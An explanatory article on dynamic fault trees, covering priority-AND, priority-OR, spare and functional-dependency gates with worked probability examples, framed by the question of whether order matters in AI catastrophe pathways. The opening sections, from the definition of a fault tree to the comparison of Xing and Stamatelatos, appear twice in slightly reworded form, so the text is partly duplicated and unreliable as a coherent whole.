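# Dynamic fault trees and order-dependent failures in AI catastrophe pathways

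## What a static fault tree records and what it leaves out

A fault tree is a diagram of how smaller failures combine to cause a larger one, such as a building losing power or a reactor losing its cooling. A static fault tree, the ordinary kind, records which combinations of failures bring the system down but not the order in which they happen. A dynamic fault tree adds elements for cases in which the order of the failures, or what has already failed, changes the outcome. Engineers developed these methods for missiles, reactors and computers, and it is an open question whether catastrophe from advanced AI calls for the dynamic kind. Dangerous capabilities could arrive before or after adequate alignment, meaning reliable ways to make an AI system do what its developers intend, and a warning incident could come before or after a dangerous deployment. If the order determines the outcome in either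 case, a static tree of AI risk may give the wrong result.

An analyst builds a fault tree from the top down, starting with the outcome to avoid, which engineers call the top event. The analyst works out what could directly cause it, does the same for each of those causes, and stops at failures that need no further breakdown, called basic events. According to Andrews and Tolo's *Dynamic and Dependent Tree Theory (D2T2)*, Watson, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, used such a tree in the 1960s to study what could cause an accidental launch of the Minuteman missile. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) reports that a calculation early in the Apollo programme put the chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back so low that NASA largely gave up quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986. In 1981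 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published what became the leading guide to fault trees, *Fault Tree Handbook (NUREG-0492)*, by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues.

A fault tree covers only one top event, and only those causes that the analyst judges realistic. It treats every event as either occurring or not occurring, so the analyst must record a valve that opens halfway as either open or failed.

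### Gates and minimal cut sets

In a building with standby power, the grid normally supplies electricity while a diesel generator stands idle, and a switch starts the generator when the grid fails. The top event in the fault tree is that the building loses power.

Gates connect the events. The output of an AND gate occurs if all its inputs have occurred, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one has. A k-out-of-n gate needs at least k of its n inputs, which suits a computer that can lose one of its three memory units but not two. A first attempt at the tree for the building needs only an AND and an OR:

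building loses power = grid fails AND (diesel fails OR switch fails)

A cut set is any set of basic events that together cause the top event, and a minimal cut set is one that stops being a cut set if any event is removed. The building's minimal cut sets are {grid, diesel} and {grid, switch}. The set {grid, diesel, switch} also cuts the power, but it is not minimal, because the grid failure and either of the other two are enough. Much of a fault tree's practical value comes from this list. A minimal cut set with a single member identifies a failure that can bring the system down alone. If a minimal cut set consists of failures of identical parts, such as two valves of the same make, a single manufacturing defect could defeat the redundancy. For large systems the list becomes unmanageable, and Stamatelatos and colleagues mention trees with more than a million minimal cut sets.

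*Fault tree analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga, 2015), a survey of over 150 papers, defines a static fault tree as a function whose input is the set S of basic events that have occurred and whose output is 1 if the top event occurs and 0 if it does not. Because S is a set, it does not record the order in which the events occurred or when they occurred. If S causes the top event, so does every larger set that contains S, which means a further failure never restores the system.

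### How the probabilities combine

If the basic events are independent, meaning that one occurring doesn't change the probability of another, the probability of an AND gate's output is the product of its input probabilities. For an OR gate, it is 1 minus the product of the probabilities that each input does *not* occur. In an example from Ruijters and Stoelinga, three events with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 feed an AND gate, which gives 0.012. That result and another event of probability 0.1 feed an OR gate, which gives 1 − (0.988 × 0.9) = 0.1108.

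It is easy to miss that the inputs to a gate are not independent. Suppose one event with probability 0.1, such as the failure of a shared power cable, feeds both sides of an AND gate. Multiplying the two input probabilities gives 0.01, but the right answer is 0.1 because both inputs are the same event. Analysts also often estimate the top event's probability by adding up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets. This works well when all of them are small, but ten independent cut sets with a probability of 0.1 each add up to 1, when the true probability is about 0.65.

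The probabilities of the basic events usually come from rates. A rate, written λ, is the chance per unit of time that an event occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. To get from a constant rate to a probability, cut a period of length t into n short slices. The event has a chance of about λt/n of occurring in each slice, so the chance that it has still not occurred after all n slices is (1 − λt/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the slices shrink, this approaches exp(−λt), which leaves

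P(event by time t) = 1 − exp(−λt)

A waiting time of this kind has an exponential distribution, with an average of 1/λ. A part with a failure rate of 0.1 per year lasts ten years on average, but it has a 9.5 per cent chance of failing within one year and a 63 per cent chance of failing within ten. When λt is below about 0.1, it is a good enough approximation of the chance of failure by time t.

If a part's failure rate is constant, its age does not affect its chance of failing, so a switch that has lasted nine years is as likely to fail next month as a new one. Stamatelatos and colleagues state that this assumes parts do not wear out and testing has already removed every defective one. Andrews and Tolo count constant failure rates among the main limitations of commercial fault tree software, since operators run many systems well into the period in which components wear out.

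Failure rates make it possible to calculate the probability of a blackout from the building's tree. Suppose the grid and the switch each fail at a rate of 0.1 per year and the diesel at 0.2 per year (figures chosen for easy arithmetic, not measured). Over one year, the probability of failure is 9.5 per cent for the grid, 9.5 per cent for the switch and 18.1 per cent for the diesel. The OR gate gives the probability that the switch or the diesel fails as 1 − (0.905 × 0.819), or 25.9 per cent. The AND gate multiplies this by the grid's 9.5 per cent, giving a probability of about 2.5 per cent for a blackout within the year. The two minimal cut sets, {grid, diesel} and {grid, switch}, have probabilities of 1.7 and 0.9 per cent respectively.

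Neither of those two figures is right for this building, and they are wrong for different reasons.

### The same events in a different order

The problem with {grid, switch} is that the switch does only one thing, at one moment. In both of the years compared below, nobody repairs anything and the grid, once down, stays down.

In one year, the switch fails in March, and nobody notices because the grid is still up. When the grid fails in June, nothing starts the diesel generator and the building loses power.

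In the other year, the grid fails in March, the switch starts the diesel, and the building keeps its power. When the switch fails in June, the diesel is already running and stays on, so the failure does no harm.

By the end of June the same two events have occurred in both years, and the diesel is sound in both, but only one building is dark. An analyst can test for order dependence by looking for two histories that contain the same events by time t, only one of which ends in the top event. If no such pair exists, the set of events alone determines the outcome.

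No static tree with these three basic events can classify both years correctly, because its output depends only on which events occurred, and the same events occurred in both years. If {grid, switch} is a cut set, the tree counts the harmless year as a blackout, and if it is not, the tree counts the blackout as harmless. The size of the error depends on the failure rates. Here the grid and the switch fail at the same rate, so either is equally likely to fail first, and half of the 0.9 per cent comes from years in which the switch's failure had no effect. If the switch failed far more often than the grid, nearly all the pairs would occur in the harmful order, and the plain AND gate would be almost right.

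Authors differ in how strongly they put the limitation, though I think the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Xing (2022), in the lecture slides *Dynamic Fault Trees*, says that static trees cannot model failures in which the order of events matters. Stamatelatos and colleagues, who use the same system of a main unit, a standby and a switch, make the milder claim that an analyst can keep the AND gate and add the condition "switch fails before primary" as a separate event.

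## What a static fault tree records and what it leaves out

A fault tree is a diagram of how smaller failures combine to cause a larger one, such as a building losing power or a reactor losing its cooling. A static fault tree, the ordinary kind, records which combinations of failures bring the system down, but not the order in which they happen. A dynamic fault tree adds elements for cases in which the order of the failures, or what has already failed, changes the outcome. Engineers developed these methods for missiles, reactors and computers, and it is an open question whether catastrophe from advanced AI calls for the dynamic kind. Dangerous capabilities could arrive before or after adequate alignment, meaning reliable ways to make an AI system do what its developers intend. A warning incident could also come before or after a dangerous deployment. If the order decides the outcome in either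 case, a static tree of AI risk may give the wrong result.

An analyst builds a fault tree from the top down, starting with the outcome to avoid, called the top event. The analyst works out what could directly cause it, does the same for each of those causes, and stops at basic events, the failures that need no further breakdown. According to Andrews and Tolo in *Dynamic and Dependent Tree Theory (D2T2)*, Watson, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, used a fault tree in the 1960s to study what could cause an accidental launch of the Minuteman missile. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) report in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that an estimate early in the Apollo programme gave astronauts such a low chance of reaching the moon and returning that it discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986. By then,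 the nuclear industry had its own guide, *Fault Tree Handbook (NUREG-0492)*, in which Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) set out the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It became the leading reference.

A fault tree covers one top event, not everything that can go wrong with a system, and includes only the causes that the analyst judges realistic. It also treats every event as either occurring or not occurring, so a valve that half opens has to be recorded as open or as failed.

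### Gates and minimal cut sets

In a building with standby power, for example, the grid normally supplies electricity, and a switch starts an idle diesel generator if the grid fails. The top event is that the building loses power.

Gates connect the events. The output of an AND gate occurs if all its inputs have occurred, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one has. A k-out-of-n gate needs at least k of its n inputs, which suits a computer that can lose one of its three memory units but not two. A first attempt at the tree for the building needs only an AND and an OR:

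building loses power = grid fails AND (diesel fails OR switch fails)

A cut set is any set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if no smaller set inside it would do the same. The building has two minimal cut sets: {grid, diesel} and {grid, switch}. The set {grid, diesel, switch} also brings the power down, but it is not minimal, because losing the grid and either of the others is enough. Much of a fault tree's practical value lies in its list of minimal cut sets. If a minimal cut set has only one member, that failure alone can bring the system down. If a set is made up of identical parts, such as two valves of the same make, a single manufacturing defect might defeat the redundancy. For large systems the list can become unmanageably long, and Stamatelatos and colleagues mention trees with more than a million minimal cut sets.

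In *Fault tree analysis*, Ruijters and Stoelinga (2015) define a static fault tree as a function whose input is the set S of basic events that have occurred and whose output is 1 if the top event occurs and 0 if it does not. The set does not record the order in which the events occurred or when they occurred. If S causes the top event, so does every larger set that contains S, which means that a further failure never restores the system.

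### How the probabilities combine

If the basic events are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one does not change the probability of another, an AND gate's probability is the product of its inputs' probabilities, and an OR gate's is 1 minus the product of the probabilities that each input does *not* occur. In an example from Ruijters and Stoelinga, three events with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 feed an AND gate, which gives 0.012. That result and another event of probability 0.1 feed an OR gate, which gives 1 − (0.988 × 0.9) = 0.1108.

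It is easy to miss that two inputs to a gate are not independent. Suppose the failure of a shared power cable, with probability 0.1, feeds both sides of an AND gate. Multiplying the input probabilities gives 0.01, but the right answer is 0.1 because both inputs are the same event. Analysts also often add up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets. This works well when all of them are small, but for ten independent cut sets with a probability of 0.1 each, the sum is 1, while the true probability that at least one occurs is 0.65.

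The probabilities of the basic events usually come from rates. A rate, written λ, is the chance per unit of time that an event occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. To get from a constant rate to a probability, cut a period of length t into n short slices. The event has a chance of about λt/n of occurring in each slice, so the chance that it has still not occurred after all n slices is (1 − λt/n) to the power n. As the slices shrink, this approaches exp(−λt), which leaves

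P(event by time t) = 1 − exp(−λt)

This waiting time is exponentially distributed, with an average of 1/λ. A part with a failure rate of 0.1 per year lasts ten years on average, but its chance of failing is 9.5 per cent within one year and 63 per cent within ten. When λt is below about 0.1, λt is a good enough approximation of the chance of failing within time t.

A constant failure rate means that a switch that has lasted nine years is exactly as likely to fail next month as a new one. Stamatelatos and colleagues note that this assumes hardware does not wear out and testing has already removed every defective part. Andrews and Tolo count the constant-rate assumption among the main limitations of commercial fault tree software, since many systems stay in service well after their components start to wear out.

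Given failure rates for its components, the building's fault tree can be used to calculate the probability of a blackout. Suppose the grid and the switch each fail at a rate of 0.1 per year and the diesel at 0.2 per year (figures invented for easy arithmetic). Over one year, the probability of failure is 9.5 per cent for the grid, 9.5 per cent for the switch and 18.1 per cent for the diesel. The OR gate gives 1 − (0.905 × 0.819), or 25.9 per cent, and the AND gate multiplies this by the grid's 9.5 per cent, giving a blackout probability of about 2.5 per cent within the year. Of the two minimal cut sets, {grid, diesel} has a probability of 1.7 per cent and {grid, switch} has a probability of 0.9 per cent.

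Both of those last figures are wrong for this building, and for different reasons.

### The same events in a different order

The problem with {grid, switch} is that the switch does its only job at one moment. We can compare two years in which nobody repairs anything and the grid, once down, stays down.

In one year, the switch fails in March, and nobody notices because the grid is still up. When the grid fails in June, nothing starts the diesel generator and the building loses power.

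In the other year, the grid fails in March, the switch starts the diesel, and the building keeps its power. When the switch fails in June, the diesel keeps running, so the failure does no harm.

By the end of June the same two events have occurred in both years, and the diesel is sound in both, but only one building is dark. Order matters to the outcome if an analyst can find two histories that contain the same events by time t, but only one of them ends in the top event. If no such pair exists, the set of events alone determines the outcome.

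No static tree with these three basic events can classify both years correctly, because its output depends only on which events occurred, and the same events occurred in both years. An analyst who keeps {grid, switch} as a cut set counts the harmless year as a blackout, and one who drops it counts the blackout as harmless. The size of the error depends on the failure rates. Here the grid and the switch fail at the same rate, so each is equally likely to fail first, and half of the 0.9 per cent comes from years in which the switch failed second and caused no blackout. If the switch failed far more often than the grid, nearly all the pairs would occur in the harmful order, and the plain AND gate would be almost right.

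Authors differ in how strongly they state the limitation. Xing (2022), in *Dynamic Fault Trees*, states that static trees cannot model failures in which the order of events is important. Stamatelatos and colleagues, who use the same arrangement of a main unit, a standby and a switch, put it more mildly, saying that an analyst can keep the AND gate and add "switch fails before primary" as a separate condition. The two positions are close, because the added condition records the order only as a label, and the analyst still has to work out its probability outside the tree.

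### When an earlier failure changes a later rate

The other cut set, {grid, diesel}, passes the test because either order leads to the top event. If the diesel breaks while idle and the grid then fails, the building goes dark. It also goes dark if the grid fails first and the diesel then breaks while running.

The probability is still wrong. The diesel's 18.1 per cent is the chance of failure within a year for a machine that runs all year, but this one stands idle until the grid fails. If the grid fails within the year, it does so on average around the middle, which leaves the diesel about half a year in which to break down. If the diesel cannot fail while idle, the chance that both fail within the year drops from 1.7 per cent to 0.9 per cent.

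Here, one failure raised the rate of another from zero to 0.2 per year. The error can also be an underestimate. In an example from Andrews and Tolo, two pumps share a load that either could carry alone. When one fails, the other has to work harder and its failure rate rises, so multiplying their ordinary failure probabilities gives too low a probability of losing both.

These two effects need different corrections, though they are easy to confuse, especially since the power supply shows both. Order dependence determines which sequences of events count as the top event, while a changed rate affects how likely those sequences are. An analyst who has overlooked only a changed rate still has the right list of minimal cut sets and just needs better probabilities. Overlooking order dependence makes the list itself wrong, which better probabilities can't fix.

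### Where dynamic fault trees came from

These problems became acute in computers that must not stop. Such computers rely on redundancy: when a processor fails, the machine detects the fault and brings in a spare. Dugan, Bavuso and Boyd (1992) analysed three such machines in *Dynamic Fault-Tree Models for Fault-Tolerant Computer Systems*. One had 16 processors, in four groups of three with four spares, connected through four network elements. If a network element failed, all the processors attached to it were cut off. In one layout, a spare could replace any processor on the same network element, so whether a processor's failure did damage depended on whether another processor on that element had already failed and taken the spare.

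Analysts could already model such cases with a Markov chain, in which a system moves between states at rates that depend only on its current state. Markov chains can represent nearly any system of this kind, but building one by hand is slow and error-prone. Dugan and colleagues had analysts continue to draw fault trees and used a program, HARP, to convert them into Markov chains. They adopted the existing priority-AND gate for ordered failures and added gates for spares, failures that trigger other failures, and events that can occur in only one order.

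The method assumes that faults are independent and occur at constant rates, that nobody repairs the system while it is in use, and that missions are short enough to make more than a few failures unlikely. These assumptions are reasonable for the 16-processor machine, whose reliability was calculated over a ten-hour mission. They are much harder to defend for events that unfold over years, in which people have time to notice a failure and respond.

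## The priority-AND gate

The priority-AND (PAND) gate, which Dugan and colleagues adopted from earlier work, fails only if all its inputs fail in a stated order. In *On the Quantitative Analysis of Priority-AND Failure Logic*, Fussell, Aber and Rahl (1976) gave an exact and an approximate method for calculating the probability that the gate fails. They assumed that the inputs are independent, fail at constant rates and stay failed. Analysts could add the approximate method to an ordinary fault tree calculation without changing the rest of it.

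By convention the order runs from left to right, so "switch PAND grid" means that the switch fails and then the grid does. With this gate, an analyst can correct the cut set that the static tree for the building got wrong:

building loses power = (switch fails PAND grid fails) OR (grid fails AND diesel fails)

If the switch fails first, the PAND gate fails when the grid fails. If the grid fails first, the gate can no longer fail, even if the switch fails later. Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2018) call this condition fail-safe in *One Net Fits All*. Their example has the same layout, with a computer in place of the building.

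A gate that stays fail-safe permanently suits a system that nobody repairs. But suppose the grid fails in March, the switch starts the diesel generator, and the grid recovers in April. The switch then breaks in May, and the grid fails again in June. The building loses power, but the gate has been fail-safe since March because only the first failure of each part counts. This is a serious restriction for a real grid, which fails and recovers many times.

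### Order is not causation

A plain AND gate fails once both inputs have failed, in either order, so whenever a PAND gate with the same inputs fails, the AND gate fails at the same moment.

In a PAND gate, A followed by B causes the output event. The gate does not imply that A causes B, though people can misread "A and then B" that way, and the two inputs may be entirely independent. The grid fails for reasons unrelated to the broken switch and would have failed that day even if the switch had worked. The broken switch changes only the consequence of the grid failure, which becomes a blackout.

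If one failure causes another, the tree needs a functional-dependency gate, in which a trigger makes other events occur. Saying that B can only follow A is an assumption about which histories are possible. Junges and colleagues distinguish this from a PAND gate, which allows both orders but fails in only one of them. The next section covers the gates for causal dependence and for a fixed order. Confusing either with a PAND gate can lead to large errors. For example, if a broken switch immediately caused a grid failure, the chance of both failures within a year would be at least the chance that the switch breaks, which is 9.5 per cent at the rate used so far. If the failures were independent, the chance of both would be much lower.

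### The probability for two events

Let A and B be independent events with constant rates a and b. We can find the probability that A occurs before B and both occur by time t by dividing the period up to time t into short intervals and considering the interval in which B occurs.

The chance that B occurs in a slice of length ds at time s is b·exp(−bs)·ds. For the order to be right, A must have occurred already, and the chance of that is 1 − exp(−as). Because the events are independent, the two chances multiply, and adding up all the slices from 0 to t gives

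P(A before B, both by t) = ∫₀ᵗ (1 − exp(−as)) · b·exp(−bs) ds

Multiplying out the bracket leaves two integrals. One is the chance that B occurs by time t at all, 1 − exp(−bt). The other is the chance that B occurs by time t while A has still not occurred, which has to come off:

P(A before B, both by t) = 1 − exp(−bt) − [b/(a+b)] · (1 − exp(−(a+b)t))

Suppose the building's switch still fails at a rate of 0.1 per year, but the building is now in a town with a worse grid, which fails at a rate of 0.5 per year. Both figures are invented. The grid has a 0.3935 chance of failing within the year. The chance that it fails while the switch still works is (0.5/0.6) × (1 − exp(−0.6)), or 0.3760. The difference, about 0.0175, is the probability of the harmful order, in which the switch fails before the grid.

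The plain AND gate gives 0.0952 × 0.3935, or 0.0374, more than twice the 0.01748 for the harmful order. As a check, swapping the two events in the priority-AND formula gives 0.01996, the chance that the grid fails first and the switch second. The probabilities for the two orders add up to 0.03744, which matches the plain AND result because, if both fail, one must fail before the other.

As t grows, both exponentials vanish and the probability approaches 1 − b/(a+b), or

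a/(a+b)

Given enough time, both the switch and the grid fail, so only the order is uncertain. In any short interval the grid is five times as likely to fail as the switch, so the switch fails first in one case out of six.

If both parts fail within a short period, their failure rates hardly affect the order. When at and bt are both small, the formula reduces to about abt²/2, while a plain AND gate gives about abt². The harmful order therefore accounts for about half of the probability that both parts fail, even if one part is much less reliable than the other. This is because each failure is about equally likely to fall anywhere in the period, which makes the two orders about equally likely.

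The building lies between these two extremes. In the first year, the harmful order accounts for 47 per cent of the cases in which both parts fail. The share falls to 26 per cent over ten years and eventually to 17 per cent. The approximation abt²/2 gives 2.5 per cent for the first year instead of 1.75 because it holds only when failures are rare, and the grid has an even chance of failing within about 17 months.

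When the first event is much more frequent than the second, a plain AND gate gives nearly the right answer only over a period long enough for the first event to have probably occurred. With a switch rate of 0.1 and a grid rate of 0.001, the harmful order, in which the switch fails before the grid, makes up only 51 per cent of the cases where both fail in the first year.

Aircraft engineers use the rare-event result as a correction factor. PTC's *Sequencing AND Gate (SAE Fault Trees Only)*, a help page for fault tree software, describes the "required order factor" in ARP4761, a guideline for assessing aircraft safety. The factor is the probability that the inputs failed in the required order, given that all of them failed, and the analyst multiplies the plain AND gate's probability by it. It is about a half for two rare failures and 0.47 for the building's first year. Calculating the factor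 accurately requires the probability of each order, so the shortcut saves work mainly when failures are rare.

### The priority-OR gate

Sometimes the second event would have prevented the harm if it had come first. Suppose a flood reaches the building before the staff close the flood barrier. A PAND gate with the inputs "flood arrives" and "barrier closes" fails only if the staff close the barrier after the flood arrives. It misses the worse case, in which they never close it.

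The priority-OR (POR) gate covers both. It fails if its first input occurs before the others, even if the others never occur. Walker and Papadopoulos (2007), in *Qualitative Temporal Analysis*, developed it from a puzzling illustration in the 1981 handbook by Vesely and colleagues. The illustration equates an exclusive-OR gate with an OR gate plus the condition that A occurs before B. Dangerous AI capability arriving before adequate alignment has the same form as the flood, since the danger is no smaller if alignment never arrives.

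The calculation is simpler than for a PAND gate. A occurs in a slice at time s with a chance of a·exp(−as)·ds, and B must not have occurred yet, which has a chance of exp(−bs). Adding up the slices gives

P(A by t, and before B) = [a/(a+b)] · (1 − exp(−(a+b)t))

Edifor, Walker and Gordon (2012), in *Quantification of priority-OR gates in temporal fault trees*, calculated the gate's probability by simulation, by a Markov chain and by a logical method of their own, and got essentially the same result each time.

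The POR gate fails if the switch breaks while the grid is still up. The table compares four gates, each with the switch as the first input and the grid as the second.

| Gate | Fails if | Moment of failure | Chance within one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | both fail | the later failure | 3.74% |
| OR | at least one fails | the earlier failure | 45.1% |
| PAND | both fail, the switch first | when the grid fails | 1.75% |
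| POR | the switch fails while the grid is up | when the switch fails | 7.52% |

The last two rows differ by 5.77 percentage points, which is the chance that the switch fails and the grid lasts the whole year. Over an unlimited period the difference disappears, because the grid is bound to fail eventually, and both gates' probabilities approach a/(a+b). Using a PAND gate for the flood would therefore cause the largest error over short periods, which often end before the staff have closed the barrier.

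Some fault tree programs treat a PAND gate as a plain AND when they work out the cut sets. Walker and Papadopoulos argue that this can understate the risk, although people often say it can only overstate it. In their main example, a primary unit A has two standbys, B and C. One sensor starts B when A's output stops, and another starts C when B's output stops. A static analysis lists {A, B, C} as a minimal cut set, as though all three units had to fail. But if B breaks while idle and A then fails, B never produces any output that could stop, so the second sensor never starts C and the system fails even though C still works.

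The static tree in the example is too optimistic because it omits a cut set. If the analyst had included "B PAND A" and a program had replaced it with "A AND B", the tree would have overestimated the risk. The substitution is dangerous when the ordered event is protective. For example, a flood barrier may be watertight only if staff fit the seal before closing the gate. Replacing this PAND with an AND also counts a barrier assembled in the wrong order as protection, and so underestimates the chance of a flood. The usual defence of the substitution, that it overestimates risk, holds if only AND and OR gates connect the PAND gate to the top event.

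### When two failures coincide

The order "A before B" does not specify what happens if A and B occur at the same instant. The handbook's definition, as quoted by Walker and Papadopoulos, requires inputs to occur in a specified sequence and does not mention ties. The two current conventions are the inclusive PAND gate, which fails if A occurs before B or at the same time, and the strict PAND gate, which fails only if A occurs before B. Walker and Papadopoulos use the strict gate and add a separate "simultaneous-AND" gate for ties.

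Both conventions give 1.75 per cent for the switch and the grid, because two independent events with continuously distributed times have zero probability of occurring at the same instant.

Ties occur when the inputs share a cause. If the switch draws power from the grid, for example, the gate's first input becomes "switch cannot act", which occurs if the switch breaks or the grid fails. The second input is still "grid fails", so both inputs occur at once when the grid fails while the switch is working. The gate's probability stays at 1.75 per cent under the strict convention, which excludes ties, but rises to 39.3 per cent under the inclusive convention, which counts every grid failure. The inclusive convention is correct here because a switch without power cannot start the diesel. A shared trigger that disables several parts at once can also produce ties, as the next section describes.

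Choosing a convention may not settle whether the gate fails. Junges and colleagues examine a tree of the same shape, in which one basic event feeds a PAND gate both directly and through an OR gate. If a program passes the failure through the OR gate first, the inclusive PAND gate fails. If it passes the failure straight to the PAND gate first, the second input seems to have occurred without the first, and the gate becomes fail-safe. They compare five interpretations of dynamic fault trees. Three avoid the problem by evaluating every gate after its inputs, but the other two allow either order, so the same diagram can have two outcomes.

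Exact ties are also an idealisation. If the switch needs ten seconds to start the diesel and breaks five seconds after the grid fails, the grid failed first, but the building still loses power. *Quantification of Simultaneous-AND Gates in Temporal Fault Trees*, by Edifor, Walker and Gordon, handles near-ties by giving the simultaneous-AND gate a time interval, and the events must occur within that interval to cause a failure.

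### An algebra of "before"

Merle and colleagues developed an algebra in which each event stands for the time at which it occurs, with infinity for an event that never does. Elderhalli, Hasan and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Fault Trees Analysis using an Integration of Theorem Proving and Model*, set out its definitions in a form that a computer can check. Writing T(A) for the time of A, an AND gate fails at the larger of T(A) and T(B), and an OR gate at the smaller. Two further operators deal with order:

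- "A before B" occurs at T(A) if T(A) is less than T(B), and otherwise never.
- "A simultaneous with B" occurs at their common time if T(A) equals T(B), and otherwise never.

For two events, "A before B" is the strict POR gate under another name. The inclusive PAND gate needs one more step:

A PAND B = B AND [(A before B) OR (A simultaneous with B)]

The bracketed term occurs at T(A) if A is no later than B. The AND gate then delays the output until B has occurred, so the whole expression occurs at T(B) if the order is right and otherwise never occurs. Removing the simultaneous term gives the strict gate. Nested gates express longer sequences, so "A, then B, then C" becomes (A PAND B) PAND C.

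With these definitions, an analyst can simplify a tree with ordered events much as they would a static tree. Elderhalli and colleagues verified more than 80 simplification rules with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof. One rule states that "A before B" and "B before A" cannot both occur. Walker and Papadopoulos warn that a program that calculates probabilities without first checking the logic will give this combination a probability above zero. For the switch and the grid, multiplying the probabilities of the two orders gives 0.00035, when the correct probability is zero.

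The algebra refers only to times, so it does not require constant rates. For any two independent events with continuous distributions, the probability of the ordered pair is

P(A before B, both by t) = ∫₀ᵗ F(s) · g(s) ds

where F(s) is the chance that A has occurred by time s, and g(s) is the probability density of B's time. Constant rates are the special case in which F(s) = 1 − exp(−as) and g(s) = b·exp(−bs). Elderhalli and colleagues did not use this freedom in their own calculations, because the program to which they passed their simplified trees, Storm, accepts only exponential distributions.

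The distribution of failure times can change the result considerably. Suppose the grid is as before but the switch wears out, so that its chance of having failed rises with the square of time and reaches the same 9.52 per cent by the end of the year. A plain AND gate still gives 3.74 per cent, because it depends only on the chance that each part has failed by the end of the year. The ordered probability drops from 1.75 to 1.10 per cent, because the switch now tends to fail later in the year, leaving the grid less time to fail after it. If failures are rare, the harmful order makes up about a third of the cases in which both parts fail, instead of half.

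## Spare, functional-dependency and sequence-enforcing gates

The priority-AND gate corrects the cut set {grid, switch}. The cut set {grid, diesel} needs a spare gate, which accounts for the time the diesel generator stands idle. Engineers use the functional-dependency (FDEP) gate for a failure that triggers others, and the sequence-enforcing (SEQ) gate for events that can occur in only one order.

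### Spare gates

A spare gate has a main part as its leftmost input, followed by one or more standby parts. When the main part fails, the gate switches to the next working standby, and it fails when none rem, Junges and colleagues divide this switch into two steps. The gate first claims a standby, which stops any other gate from using it, and then activates it, which raises the standby's failure rate from a passive to an active value.

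The dormancy factor, d, is a spare's passive failure rate divided by its active failure rate. It is 0 for a cold spare, which cannot fail while idle, and 1 for a hot spare, which fails at the same rate on standby as in service. A warm spare has a value in between. In one of the computers that Dugan and colleagues analysed, an active processor failed at 1.99 per million hours and a warm spare at 1.0, so d was about 0.5.

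Suppose a main pump and an identical spare each have an active rate r, and nobody repairs either. The main pump fails in a short slice of time at s with a chance of r·exp(−rs)·ds. A cold spare then starts up with t − s left to run, and its chance of failing in that time is 1 − exp(−r(t−s)). Multiplying the two and adding up the slices gives

P(both fail by t) = ∫₀ᵗ r·exp(−rs) · [1 − exp(−r(t−s))] ds

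Multiplying out the bracket leaves two integrals. One is the chance that the main pump fails by t, which is 1 − exp(−rt). In the other, the exponents −rs and −r(t−s) always add up to −rt, so the integrand is the constant r·exp(−rt), and over a period of length t it comes to rt·exp(−rt). Subtracting this leaves

P(both fail by t) = 1 − (1 + rt)·exp(−rt)

The formula subtracts from 1 the chance of no failure by time t, exp(−rt), and the chance of exactly one, rt·exp(−rt). With rt = 0.1, it gives 1 − (1.1 × 0.9048), or 0.0047.

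A warm spare can fail before the main pump does. While both pumps are sound, the main one fails at rate r and the spare at rate dr, so the first failure arrives at a rate of (1 + d)r. Whichever pump fails first, the other then has to carry the load alone, at rate r. The same kind of sum gives

P(both fail by t) = 1 − [(1+d)/d]·exp(−rt) + (1/d)·exp(−(1+d)rt)

For a hot spare, with d = 1, this becomes (1 − exp(−rt))², the same as for a plain AND gate. *Formal Probabilistic Analysis of Dynamic Fault Trees in HOL4* (Elderhalli, Ahmad and colleagues, 2018) also defines the hot spare gate as failing at the later of the two failure times. The table uses r = 0.1 per year.

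| Spare | Dormancy factor | Chance that both pumps fail within one year | Average time until both have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0 | 0.0047 | 20 years |
| Warm | 0.5 | 0.0069 | 16.7 years |
| Hot (plain AND) | 1 | 0.0091 | 15 years |

When failures are rare, the probability is about (1 + d)(rt)²/2. A plain AND gate therefore overestimates it by a factor of about two for a cold spare, and by about a third for a spare with a dormancy factor of a half. The gap narrows over long periods. After thirty years the probability is 80 per cent with a cold spare and 90 per cent with a hot one.

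A spare gate assumes that the changeover always works, so the building still needs its PAND gate for the switch:

building loses power = (switch fails PAND grid fails) OR SPARE(grid, diesel)

With the original failure rates of 0.1 per year for the grid and the switch and 0.2 for the diesel, the static tree gave a 2.5 per cent chance of a blackout within a year. Treating the diesel as a cold spare and counting switch failures only when they occur in the harmful order reduces this to 1.3 per cent. The static estimate was nearly double what it should have been, even though every basic event had the right rate for a part in service.

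Leaving a spare unpowered can also help in ways that a spare gate does not represent. Dugan and colleagues found that unpowered spares cut their 16-processor machine's chance of failure by about a third, mostly because running fewer processors made near-coincident faults less likely. In a near-coincident fault, a second component fails while the machine is still recovering from an earlier fault.

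### Spares that several gates share

Two spare gates can share a standby. Junges and colleagues use the example of a motorbike with one spare wheel, which can replace the front or back wheel but not both. If each wheel in use fails at rate r and the spare is cold, two wheels are in use until the second failure, which stops the motorbike. The chance that it stops by time t is the cold formula with 2r in place of r, or 1.8 per cent when rt = 0.1. If each wheel had its own spare, the chance would be 0.9 per cent. An analyst who models the shared wheel as two separate spares would therefore estimate about half the true risk.

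Only one gate at a time can use a shared spare, which does not suit every system. Junges (2015), in *Simplifying Dynamic Fault Trees by Graph Rewriting*, describes two radios whose power supplies share a backup generator that can run both radios at once. Because a spare gate lets only one radio claim the generator, the tree counts the system as failed when the other radio's supply fails, although both radios would still work. Junges gives a workaround using an FDEP gate but considers such workarounds poor practice because they are hard to understand.

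### Functional-dependency gates

A functional-dependency (FDEP) gate has one trigger and one or more dependent events. When the trigger occurs, every dependent event occurs with it. The dependent events can also occur on their own, without affecting the trigger. Most gates pass a failure up towards the top event, but an FDEP gate causes basic events elsewhere in the tree to occur.

Dugan and colleagues used the gate to compare layouts of their 16-processor machine, with the network elements as triggers. The machine was at least five times as likely to fail with its four spare processors spread across the four network elements as with all the spares on one element. When the spares were spread out, losing two network elements could disable two of the three processors in a group and leave no spare to replace them. Losing any two elements was not enough to stop the machine when all the spares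 were on one.

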